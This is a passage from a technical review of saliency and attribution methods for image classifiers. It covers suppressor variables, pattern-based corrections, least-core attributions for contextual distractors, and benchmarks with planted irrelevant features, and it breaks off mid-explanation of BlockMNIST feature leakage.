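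The table compares the methods on ResNet-101. Insertion and deletion are the two parts of the faithfulness test described above, and higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. Relative sensitivity is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image. Object overlap compares the bright parts of the map with the object's outline.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Max-sensitivity | Relative sensitivity | Object overlap |
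|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.078 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.372 | 88.4 | 0.045 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.000086 | 1.07 | 0.162 |

ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients when measured by max-sensitivity. Most of this difference arises because ERIG produces smaller numbers, which lower max-sensitivity. ERIG is still about 28 times as stable when measured by relative sensitivity. The choice of measure also reverses the ranking of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on this network. SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity was a fifth of that of Integrated Gradients, but its relative sensitivity was more than three times as high.

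Even the relative measure may make ERIG look more stable than it is. A large, nearly uniform background adds to a map's total magnitude without helping to distinguish pixels, so changes in the informative part look small by comparison. A rank correlation between the old and new maps would avoid this problem.

The same caution applies to the noise scores that Myana and colleagues propose. One of them is the negative logarithm of the variance among neighbouring values, estimated by sliding a small filter over the map. On ResNet-101, Integrated Gradients scores 6.6, IDGI 9.4 and ERIG 16.8. Dividing every value in a map by 10 would raise its score by 2 without changing how the heatmap looks. The score also kept rising with $\tau$, even where the map was becoming too uniform to be useful. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

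Squared slopes appear to account for most of the gain in faithfulness on this network, since IDGI and ERIG have almost the same insertion and deletion scores. Guided Integrated Gradients had a better noise score (8.0) than Integrated Gradients, but did worse on both faithfulness tests and on relative sensitivity. So reducing path noise can help, but a method can also reduce it by discarding something useful.

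Another experiment by Myana and colleagues is relevant to whether the fluctuations matter to the network. They multiplied each of ERIG's shares by the sign of the pixel's slope, so that a pixel whose slope keeps changing sign along the path tends to cancel out. On ResNet-101, object overlap rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the insertion score worsened from 0.489 to 0.311 and the deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.700. They suggest that background and texture tend to have slopes of inconsistent sign, so cancelling them makes the object stand out, although the network still responds when those pixels are removed.

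## Theories of distracting features

A suppressor is a background pixel that carries no evidence for the class, but that a classifier can depend on to cancel noise in another pixel. A contextual distractor is an image region that lowers the class score when added to the rest of the image. Mathematical theories predict when attribution methods will highlight suppressors and contextual distractors. Researchers have relied mainly on experiments to study unfiltered features, which are irrelevant but still pass through the ReLU gates.

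### Pixels that cancel noise in other pixels

Suppose one pixel lies on an object and another on the wall behind it. The object's pixel records a signal $s$, which determines the class, plus the lighting $d$ in the room. The wall's pixel records only the lighting:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The lighting is unrelated to the class, so the wall alone is useless for prediction. But a classifier that sees both pixels can recover the signal exactly, since $x_1-x_2=s$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same two equations as its basic example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could act as suppressors in photographs.

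The table shows what happens for $s=3$ when the lighting drops from 7 to 2.

| Lighting | Pixels | Class score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (10, 7) | 3 | (1, −1) | (10, −7) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | 3 | (1, −1) | (5, −2) |

In absolute value, the saliency map gives the wall as much attribution as the object, so the suppressor makes the map noisy but leaves it perfectly stable. Gradient times input also assigns attribution to the wall, and its values change with the lighting even though the score stays at 3, so the suppressor makes it both noisy and unstable. Completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the attributions add up to 3 in both rows. The basic LRP rule and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline give the same values as gradient times input for this classifier.

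The instability is mild, however. The image and the map both move by a distance of about 7.1, so a tiny change in lighting would change the map only slightly. A linear suppressor could explain why some maps drift with brightness, but not why they change abruptly after an invisible perturbation, as in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, because that requires the slopes to change.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how much attribution a suppressor receives in a slightly more general case. The first feature contains the class signal plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The second contains only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$ and correlation $c$ with the noise in the first. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights have the ratio

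$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

For $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Whenever $c$ isn't zero, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP generally give the suppressor some attribution. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve this problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

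These formulas apply to a linear classifier with two features and normally distributed noise. Wilming and colleagues also point out that real suppressors probably have some relation to the class, which makes it unclear how much attribution they should receive.

### Weights and patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues addressed this problem for the analysis of brain recordings in 2014 by distinguishing a model's weights from its patterns. The weights, also called the filter, describe how to extract the signal from the data, while the pattern describes where the signal appears. In the lighting example, the weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because a change in $s$ affects only the object's pixel.

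If the wall reflects only half the light, so that $x_2=d/2$, the classifier needs the weights (1, −2) to cancel the lighting. The saliency map then gives the wall twice as much attribution as the object, although the pattern is still (1, 0). Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights in a linear model. They make an exception for noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, because no other pixel can cancel it and the weights therefore tend to line up with the signal.

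To convert weights $w$ into a pattern $a$, one multiplies them by the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma_x$, and divides by the variance of the output $y$:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_y^2}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

Each entry measures how one input varies with the output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, the covariance between the object's pixel and the output equals the variance of $s$, which gives an entry of 1. The wall's pixel has zero covariance with the output, so the conversion recovers the pattern (1, 0).

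*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights are often nonzero for sources that have no relevant signal and are useful only for cancelling correlated noise.

The conversion requires data as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights would have a completely different meaning if the features were independent. A weight of −1 on $x_2$ could then mean that $x_2$ is evidence against the class, and no method that uses only the weights could distinguish the two cases.

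### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks by treating each unit as a small linear model with its own signal and distractor. For a single unit, gradient times input and the basic LRP rule give the sum of two parts. For the bright image, with $\odot$ meaning entry-by-entry multiplication, these are

$$w\odot x=w\odot s+w\odot d=(3,0)+(7,-7)$$

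The 7 and the −7 cancel when the unit adds up the entries in the forward pass, but they can't cancel in an attribution map because they appear at different pixels. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of LRP maps to these leftover terms.

They proposed two corrections. PatternNet replaces each weight vector $w$ with its pattern $a$ in the backward pass, to show the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution replaces $w$ with $w\odot a$, to show how much each part of the signal contributed. In the lighting example, $w\odot a$ is (1, 0), and multiplying by the score gives (3, 0) in both bright and dim light, so the correction removes both the noise and the instability.

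Estimating patterns is harder in a ReLU network, because a unit needs to cancel distractors only when its gate is open. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for positive and negative inputs to the gate. To judge an estimate $\hat s(x)$ of the signal, they subtract it from the input and check how well any linear combination $v$ of the remainder still predicts the unit's output:

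$$\rho=1-\max_v\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w^Tx,\ v^T(x-\hat s(x))\big)$$

A score near 1 means that the estimate has captured nearly all the information about the output that such a linear combination could recover.

On VGG-16, the weights captured some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers they did little better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better throughout. This suggests that distractors strongly influence the weights of a real network too. The comparison favours the patterns, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same criterion they used for scoring. However, they measured the scores on images not used to fit the patterns.

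Another experiment replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the patches that had the most attribution. The classifier's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, when PatternAttribution ranked the patches. But a version with a single linear pattern per unit, which is closer to Haufe's original method, did worse than gradient times input. Removing distractors linearly was therefore not enough, and the gain depended on handling the gates separately.

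Kindermans and colleagues judged the clarity of the maps by eye and didn't measure their stability. The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues also worked on PatternAttribution, so correcting for distractors doesn't remove the instability that comes from the network's gates and curvature.

PatternAttribution also inherits the gradient's problem with saturation. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, combined the lighting example with the saturating function from Sundararajan and colleagues:

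$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

When the signal is 2 and the distractor is 0.5, the pixels are (2.5, 0.5) and the output is 1. The output is saturated, so PatternAttribution gives (0, 0). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (1.25, −0.25), which avoids the saturation problem but assigns attribution to the distractor. Schwarzenberg and Castle's hybrid applies PatternAttribution's modified gradient at every step of the integration path and gives (1.25, 0).

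The hybrid removes the noise in this example, but not the instability. If the distractor rises to 1, the pixels become (3, 1) and the hybrid gives (1.5, 0), although the output is still 1. The distractor affects the result because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel value, and the first pixel also contains the distractor. In a patch-removal test with VGG-16 on 50,000 photographs, the hybrid outperformed nine other methods, including the two it combines, though different settings for some of those methods could change the ranking.

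Suppressors can also attract attribution in a nonlinear classifier. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two signals and one distractor:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, which the classifier can compute from the sign of the product $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1-s_2)$. For $s_1=2$ and $s_2=-1$ it is $(-1,\ 2,\ 3)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the largest gradient component.

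PatternLocal fits a linear model around one image and uses similar training images to convert the model's weights into a pattern. In this example, the suppressor's attribution becomes zero. The derivation assumes that features are correlated in the same way among the similar images as across the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, that correlation would fade and the pattern would move back towards the gradient.

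### Whether a suppressor deserves attribution

One can object that the classifier does use the wall's pixel. Blacking out the wall in the bright image raises the score from 3 to 10. Gradient times input predicts this increase because it gives the wall −7. PatternAttribution gives the wall 0, which wrongly suggests that the score would not change. If faithfulness means reflecting what the model uses, the noisier map is more faithful.

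Haufe and colleagues reply that faithfulness tests share the flaw of the methods they evaluate. Blacking out the wall breaks the link between the two pixels, so the suppressor also counts as important in the test. If the lighting changes instead, both pixels change together and the score stays at 3. They argue that such examples call into question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature. They also say that a method should attribute importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the class.

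Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain why this matters with a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker that reveals it differs between them. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A doctor who sees attribution assigned to sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

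The two sides are answering different questions. Gradient times input correctly shows what this linear classifier would do if one input changed alone. The pattern shows which inputs are evidence for the class, which is a question about the data rather than the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues similarly that, for Shapley values, the right choice depends on the application. A developer testing how to break a classifier needs to know about distracting features such as the wall, but a pathologist looking for signs of a disease would be misled by a map that highlighted them.

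Removing suppressors therefore gives a cleaner map but hides part of the computation. It can also make the map less specific to the image. In an experiment with planted suppressors, Wilming and colleagues noticed that PatternAttribution's maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. Such maps would be stable partly because they depend little on the image.

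### Regions that lower the class score

Suppressors are defined by their relation to the class across a whole dataset. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, instead define a contextual distractor for one image and one class. Let $v(T)$ be the class score when only the patches in the set $T$ are visible and a fixed colour fills the rest. If $N$ is the whole image, a region $D$ is a contextual distractor of strength $\gamma>0$ when

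$$v(N)-v(N\setminus D)\le-\gamma$$

Adding the region to the otherwise complete image lowers the class score by at least $\gamma$, even if the predicted class stays the same.

A suppressor may meet this definition in one image but not in another. In the lighting example, suppose the fixed colour is a grey of value 4. In bright light, covering the wall raises the score from 3 to 6, so the wall is a contextual distractor. In dim light, covering it lowers the score from 3 to 1, so the wall counts as helpful.

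The interesting cases are regions whose effect changes sign. Let $t$ be how much of the rest of the image is visible and $q$ how much of the region, both between 0 and 1, and let the score be

$$10t+(4-6t)\,q$$

The region raises the score from 0 to 4 when nothing else is visible, but lowers it from 10 to 8 when everything else is visible. Shapley values average the region's effect over the two orders in which the region and the rest of the image could appear, so the region receives a positive attribution of (4 − 2)/2 = +1 even though it lowers the score of the actual image.

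With $m$ other patches, the Shapley value of a region treated as a single player is

$$\phi_D=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the region's average effect when $k$ of the other patches are visible. Only the last term, $r_m$, describes the complete image. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that $r_k$ never rises as more patches appear. Under this assumption, an average that puts more weight on nearly complete images gives the region less attribution. They warn against taking this too far, since such an average could miss real support that the region gives when less of the image is visible.

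### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with the least core, another way to divide a total among players in game theory. An allocation $\psi$ gives every patch a share, and $\psi(T)$ is the total share of a group $T$. The shares must add up to the score of the complete image. A group has a shortfall if its share is less than the score it achieves alone. The least core consists of the allocations that make the largest shortfall $\varepsilon$ as small as possible:

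$$\min\ \varepsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad \psi(N)=v(N),\qquad \psi(T)\ge v(T)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every group } T$$

Applying this condition to everything except the region limits what the region can receive. With $\varepsilon^*$ for the smallest achievable value,

$$\psi(D)=v(N)-\psi(N\setminus D)\le v(N)-v(N\setminus D)+\varepsilon^*\le-\gamma+\varepsilon^*$$

If $\varepsilon^*$ is smaller than $\gamma$, every least-core allocation gives the distractor negative attribution. Otherwise, the attribution may be positive. In the example with two parts, the rest of the image scores 10 alone and the region scores 4 alone, but together they score only 8. The two shares therefore fall short of the individual scores by 6 in total, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 3. The least-core allocation is then 7 for the rest and 1 for the region, the same as the Shapley values. The paper's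 main theorem likewise guarantees a difference between the two methods only when $\varepsilon^*$ is small enough.

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives a six-player example in which the methods differ. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors contribute 5 each. The game adds a bonus of 60 if all four useful players are present without a distractor. The four useful players together therefore score 100 by themselves, 45 with one distractor and 50 with both.

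In a random order, a distractor usually adds 5. It destroys the bonus of 60 only if it arrives fifth, after all the useful players and before the other distractor. This happens in 1 of 30 orders, so the distractor's Shapley value is 5 − 60/30 = 3. The four useful players together receive only 44, a shortfall of 56.

The useful players could score 100 on their own and the pair of distractors could score 10, but the total available is only 50. Together, the two groups therefore receive 60 less than they could score separately. The least core minimizes the largest shortfall, so it splits the 60 evenly, with each group falling short by 30. Every least-core allocation gives the useful players 70 together and the distractors −20 together, but the individual shares can vary, as the table shows.

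| Player | Shapley | Least core: solver's choice | Least core: minimum norm | Least core: nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, contributes 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, contributes 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, contributes 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, contributes 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

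Two maps could disagree even though both belong to the least core, depending on how the allocation is selected. The minimum-norm allocation, which has the smallest sum of squares, shows both distractors as harmful but obscures the differences between useful players. The nucleolus, which minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest and so on, preserves those differences. When no selection rule is specified, a standard solver returns an allocation that gives one distractor a positive value, +5.

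The two papers' definitions differ slightly. Kera and colleagues require a distractor to do harm in some context, and each distractor here does. Nagarajan and colleagues require harm in the complete image. The two distractors meet that condition only as a pair, because removing just one lowers the score from 50 to 45. A method that removes one region at a time from the complete image would therefore miss both.

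Computing the least core exactly requires a score for every possible group, which is impossible for images. Kera and colleagues tested the usual shortcut, sampling groups, on 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players. They measured average precision, a ranking score where 1 is perfect. With every group included, the minimum-norm rule scored 1.00 at finding distractors and Shapley values scored 0.79. With a 10% sample, these scores fell to 0.88 and 0.55. The minimum-norm rule still scored 0.98 at finding useful players, so sampling mainly weakened its ability to find distractors, which was the reason for choosing the least core.

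### Tests with markers and photographs

Nagarajan and colleagues first created distractors deliberately by adding a red marker to every dog image, 30% of cat images and no bird images. They then trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to distinguish the three animals. The marker might support a cat prediction when little else is visible, because it rules out a bird, but when the cat is clearly visible, the marker is mostly evidence for a dog.

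They divided each image into 64 patches and measured how the marker changed the cat score in different contexts, or sets of other visible patches. They ranked the contexts from weakest to strongest by the cat score without the marker. For each network, they kept 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the score on average in the weakest 20% of contexts and lowered it in the strongest 20%. The table shows these effects and the average attribution per marker patch. The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value but weights every set of patches equally, so most of its contexts show about half the image.

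| Network | Effect, weak contexts | Effect, strong contexts | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.351 | −0.373 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.917 | −1.331 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

Shapley values gave the marker more attribution than the least core did on both networks, but the least core marked it as harmful only on the transformer. Much of the gap in attribution depends on how the average weights the contexts. When Nagarajan and colleagues changed the Banzhaf weighting so that contexts contained 80% of the patches on average instead of 20%, the gap for ResNet-50 fell from 0.457 to −0.145, so the average gave the marker less attribution than the least core did.

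The least-core allocations were also approximate, since each came from 6,400 random groups of patches, plus the empty and complete images, out of about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible groups. The proof relies on the group that contains everything except the distractor, but random groups contain about half the patches, so the sample will almost never include that one. The gap is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee for these approximate allocations.

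They then looked for naturally occurring distractors in Salient ImageNet, which marks visual features that networks rely on and records whether people consider them part of the main object. They kept regions outside the main object whose effect changed from positive in weak contexts to negative in strong ones. This left 354 cases for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, all in correctly classified images. For comparison, they randomly chose 200 regions per network that affected the prediction but didn't show this reversal.

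| Network | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Cases where Shapley is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Contextual distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Random regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contextual distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In a photograph of a stove, the distractor was the fire. Adding the fire to one set of visible patches lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley attribution was still 3.60, compared with 0.85 under the least core. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the US flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's Shapley attribution was 3.76, compared with 1.77 under the least core.

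The results for random regions suggest that Shapley values don't simply give every region more attribution. But the main result is less surprising because the selected regions had to show the reversal that leads averages to over-credit a region. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the results describe these selected cases, not ImageNet as a whole. The search also tested the strongest 30% of sampled contexts, whereas the definition refers to the complete image. The least core still gave these regions positive attribution on average, so it reduced their credit but didn't generally mark them as harmful.

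### From Shapley values to gradient maps

This theory concerns Shapley values and related averages over sets of patches. It doesn't directly apply to the plain gradient, which describes small changes to the complete image. In the example with the score $10t+(4-6t)q$, the slope for the region at the complete image is 4 − 6 = −2, so the plain gradient has the correct sign. A saliency map that shows absolute values would still highlight the region, giving it a value of 2, compared with 4 for the rest of the image.

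Integrated Gradients is more susceptible to contextual distractors because it averages the slope along a path from an empty image to a complete one. The region's slope falls from 4 to −2 along this path and averages +1, the same as the region's Shapley value. Integrated Gradients maps might therefore give contextual distractors misleading positive attribution, but Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this.

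The only gradient-based methods in the experiments are Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which appear in an appendix test that doesn't examine distractors. The test averages each heatmap within 64 patches, rescales the values to add up to the image's score, and finds the largest shortfall among 4,096 sampled groups. Over 100 ImageNet images, this shortfall averaged 0.699 for Grad-CAM, 0.690 for Grad-CAM++, 0.685 for Shapley values and 0.582 for the least core. The least core has an advantage because it minimises exactly this quantity. The other three are nearly tied, with standard deviations of about 0.15.

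Nagarajan and colleagues call their attributions "context-stable", by which they mean that no group of patches has a large shortfall. They don't perturb images to measure how much the maps change, or compare maps across training seeds, so their experiments provide no evidence that removing contextual distractors makes gradient maps steadier. They also don't measure whether it makes the maps less speckled.

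## Controlled experiments with planted irrelevant features

No correct saliency map is available for a real classifier, so nobody can tell which specks in the map of an ordinary photograph are wrong. Researchers therefore build images from parts and control how each part relates to the class. If they plant a pattern unrelated to the class, any attribution to it counts as a false positive.

That verdict depends on the rule, adopted by Wilming and colleagues, that only pixels statistically associated with the class are important. A classifier may still ignore some informative pixels because it does not need them, so most of these benchmarks penalise attribution outside the informative area more than missing attribution inside it.

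### Two blobs on a small image

Wilming and colleagues turned the lighting example into images of 8 by 8 pixels:

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,d\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta$$

Here $y$ is the class (1 or −1), $a$ is the signal pattern, $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the class, $d$ is the distractor pattern, and $\eta$ is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal pattern has blobs in the upper left and lower left. The distractor pattern has blobs in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right blob is a suppressor.

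They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were almost always right when the signal was strongest. Even then, the plain gradient, LIME, SHAP and LRP all gave substantial attribution to the upper right blob. LRP gave that blob much more attribution than it gave the lower left blob, the only place where the signal appears without the distractor. PatternNet and the linear pattern recovered both signal blobs and gave no attribution to the right half of the image. PatternAttribution also gave none to the right half, but it gave little to the upper left blob.

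One of the benchmark's scores is the probability that a random informative pixel outranks a random uninformative one, which is 0.5 for a random map. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, while the pattern methods came close to 1. The pattern methods have a built-in advantage because they measure how each pixel varies with the classifier's output, and the benchmark defines importance similarly.

The gradient maps were among the least sparse. The noise is correlated across the whole image, so almost any pixel can help cancel noise in another, and putting some weight nearly everywhere helps the classifier. This is direct evidence that suppressors can produce scattered attribution. The benchmark can't test instability in the plain gradient, because a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image.

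### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear classifiers. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest task, a T in one corner indicates one class and an L in the opposite corner indicates the other. In another task, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. In a third, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both added to the background or both subtracted from it) or opposite signs.

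In this last task, each shape is positive half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The earlier definition from Wilming and colleagues would therefore wrongly count no pixel as important. Clark and colleagues use a wider definition that also counts pixels tied to the class by construction.

The background determines whether an image contains suppressors. White noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, so it creates none. Smoothed noise creates them because it makes nearby pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape contains some of the same noise as a pixel under it. A third background uses ImageNet photographs.

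Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of classifier. The methods often failed to do significantly better than maps that ignore the classifier, such as random values and the output of edge detectors. Different types of classifier also gave very different maps. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that the edge detectors had an advantage because the shapes have sharp outlines.

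*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), which gathers these datasets on one platform, notes that the amount of suppression in the tetromino images isn't specified exactly. Gjølbye and colleagues came closer to controlling it by mixing white and smoothed noise in chosen proportions while keeping the signal strength fixed. On the task with both shapes, every method except their own got worse as the share of smoothed noise rose. This is good evidence that suppressors also attract attribution in nonlinear classifiers, although smoothing also changes the texture of the background.

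### PatternLocal

The method that held steady was PatternLocal, the local version of the conversion from weights to patterns. The linear model that it fits around one image has weights $w$ on a simplified version $h(x)$ of the image, such as a list of patches. PatternLocal applies this model to the training images, giving outputs $\tilde y=w^Th(x)$, and computes the pattern $a$:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[h(x),\tilde y]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y]+\lambda}$$

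The subscript $\Pi$ means that training images similar to the one being explained get more weight, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few images are similar.

PatternLocal beat the other methods on the tasks with both shapes and on those with moving shapes, although edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes over smoothed noise. However, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to match the known answers on separate validation images. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, while the plain gradient had none. Nobody can tune a method this way on real photographs, where the answers are unknown.

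The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. In the table, displacement is the average distance the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image. The last two columns include only attributions above 0.9 on a scale whose maximum is 1, and lower values are better in every column.

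| Method | Displacement, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Displacement, top only | Share outside lesions, top only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.97 | 0.196 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.93 | 0.171 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.89 | 0.166 | 0.54 |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.96 | 0.185 | 1.00 |

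Across the whole attribution map, PatternLocal did worse than the plain gradient and even the edge detector. Its strongest attributions were closer to the lesions than those of any other method, but 83% of them still fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients. Some attribution outside the lesions is unavoidable because PatternLocal scores whole patches, which can straddle a lesion's edge. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods holds for most of the tetromino tasks but not for the scans.

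PatternLocal also needs training images in which a given position shows roughly the same thing in every image, which is nearly true of brain scans but not of ordinary photographs.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to real photographs and varied only how well it predicted the class. They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was evidence for "dog". In a balanced set, half of each class had it. A third set had no watermarks.

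If attribution reflects what a classifier has learned about the class, the first set should produce the most attribution on the watermark. If suppression matters most, the balanced set should produce more than the set without watermarks, because a classifier trained on the balanced set has to remove the watermark from the animal underneath. Attribution may instead follow whatever stands out visually, regardless of training.

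The classifiers learned different things. The one trained with informative watermarks ranked a random dog image above a random cat image 92% of the time when the test images also had informative watermarks, but only 79% of the time when the test watermarks were balanced.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. After all three kinds of training, this ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one. For the classifiers trained on informative and balanced watermarks, whether the test image had a watermark explained 61 to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3%. Pooling test images with and without watermarks somewhat understates the second figure, but it is still only about 5 to 10% of the variation left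 after accounting for the watermark's presence.

The suppression hypothesis failed here, because the watermark received more attribution in classifiers trained without watermarks than in those trained on the balanced set. Some of that attribution may be faithful, since watermarks did affect the output of the classifier trained without them. Its ranking accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on test images where most dogs and few cats had a watermark.

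Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence drives attribution far more than information about the class. Their follow-up test suggests that some methods respond more specifically to the pixels' numerical values. They inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and retrained the classifiers. The pictures looked the same, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training. These methods multiply by the pixel's value, or do something close to it, and a watermark that brightens the picture has high values in the first encoding and low values in the second. Kindermans and colleagues found the same dependence on an arbitrary zero by shifting the inputs.

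Another version of LRP highlighted the watermark in both encodings, as did Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, so multiplication by pixel values can't explain all the results. The study didn't test the plain gradient, which involves no such multiplication, so the study's result doesn't directly explain noise in saliency maps.

### Do the pixels with the largest gradients matter most?

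Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, did test the plain gradient. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest with those it ranks lowest. They keep the top $k$% of pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, train a new network on the result and record its test accuracy. They do the same with the bottom $k$% and subtract:

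$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining matters because the original network was never trained on images with most pixels missing, and could fail on them for that reason alone.

A small fully connected network trained on house numbers scored above zero, but a similar network trained on pictures of clothing did no better than a random ranking. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

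Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the new network may rely on different features from the original one. The shape of the blacked-out area might also reveal what the object is. To avoid these problems, they built images in which they knew which part was informative.

### Digits and null blocks

A BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, and this digit is the image's class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. The signal block is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

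Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the saliency maps of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. The null block had not changed, so its lines alone can't explain why the earlier maps highlighted it. They did so because a digit could have appeared there.

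Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the saliency map of one image also highlights places where evidence appears in other images. They explain it with images of ten pixels. Only one pixel is nonzero, somewhere among the first five, and its value is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The last five pixels are always zero. A network with two hidden units can solve this task:

$$S=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-\dots-x_5)$$

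Suppose the third pixel is 1. It opens the first unit's gate, and the score is 1. The backward pass then sends a gradient of 1 through that gate to all five of the unit's input pixels, so the saliency map is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the third pixel contains evidence, but the map gives four empty pixels the same attribution.

A network can avoid this by giving every pixel its own gates:

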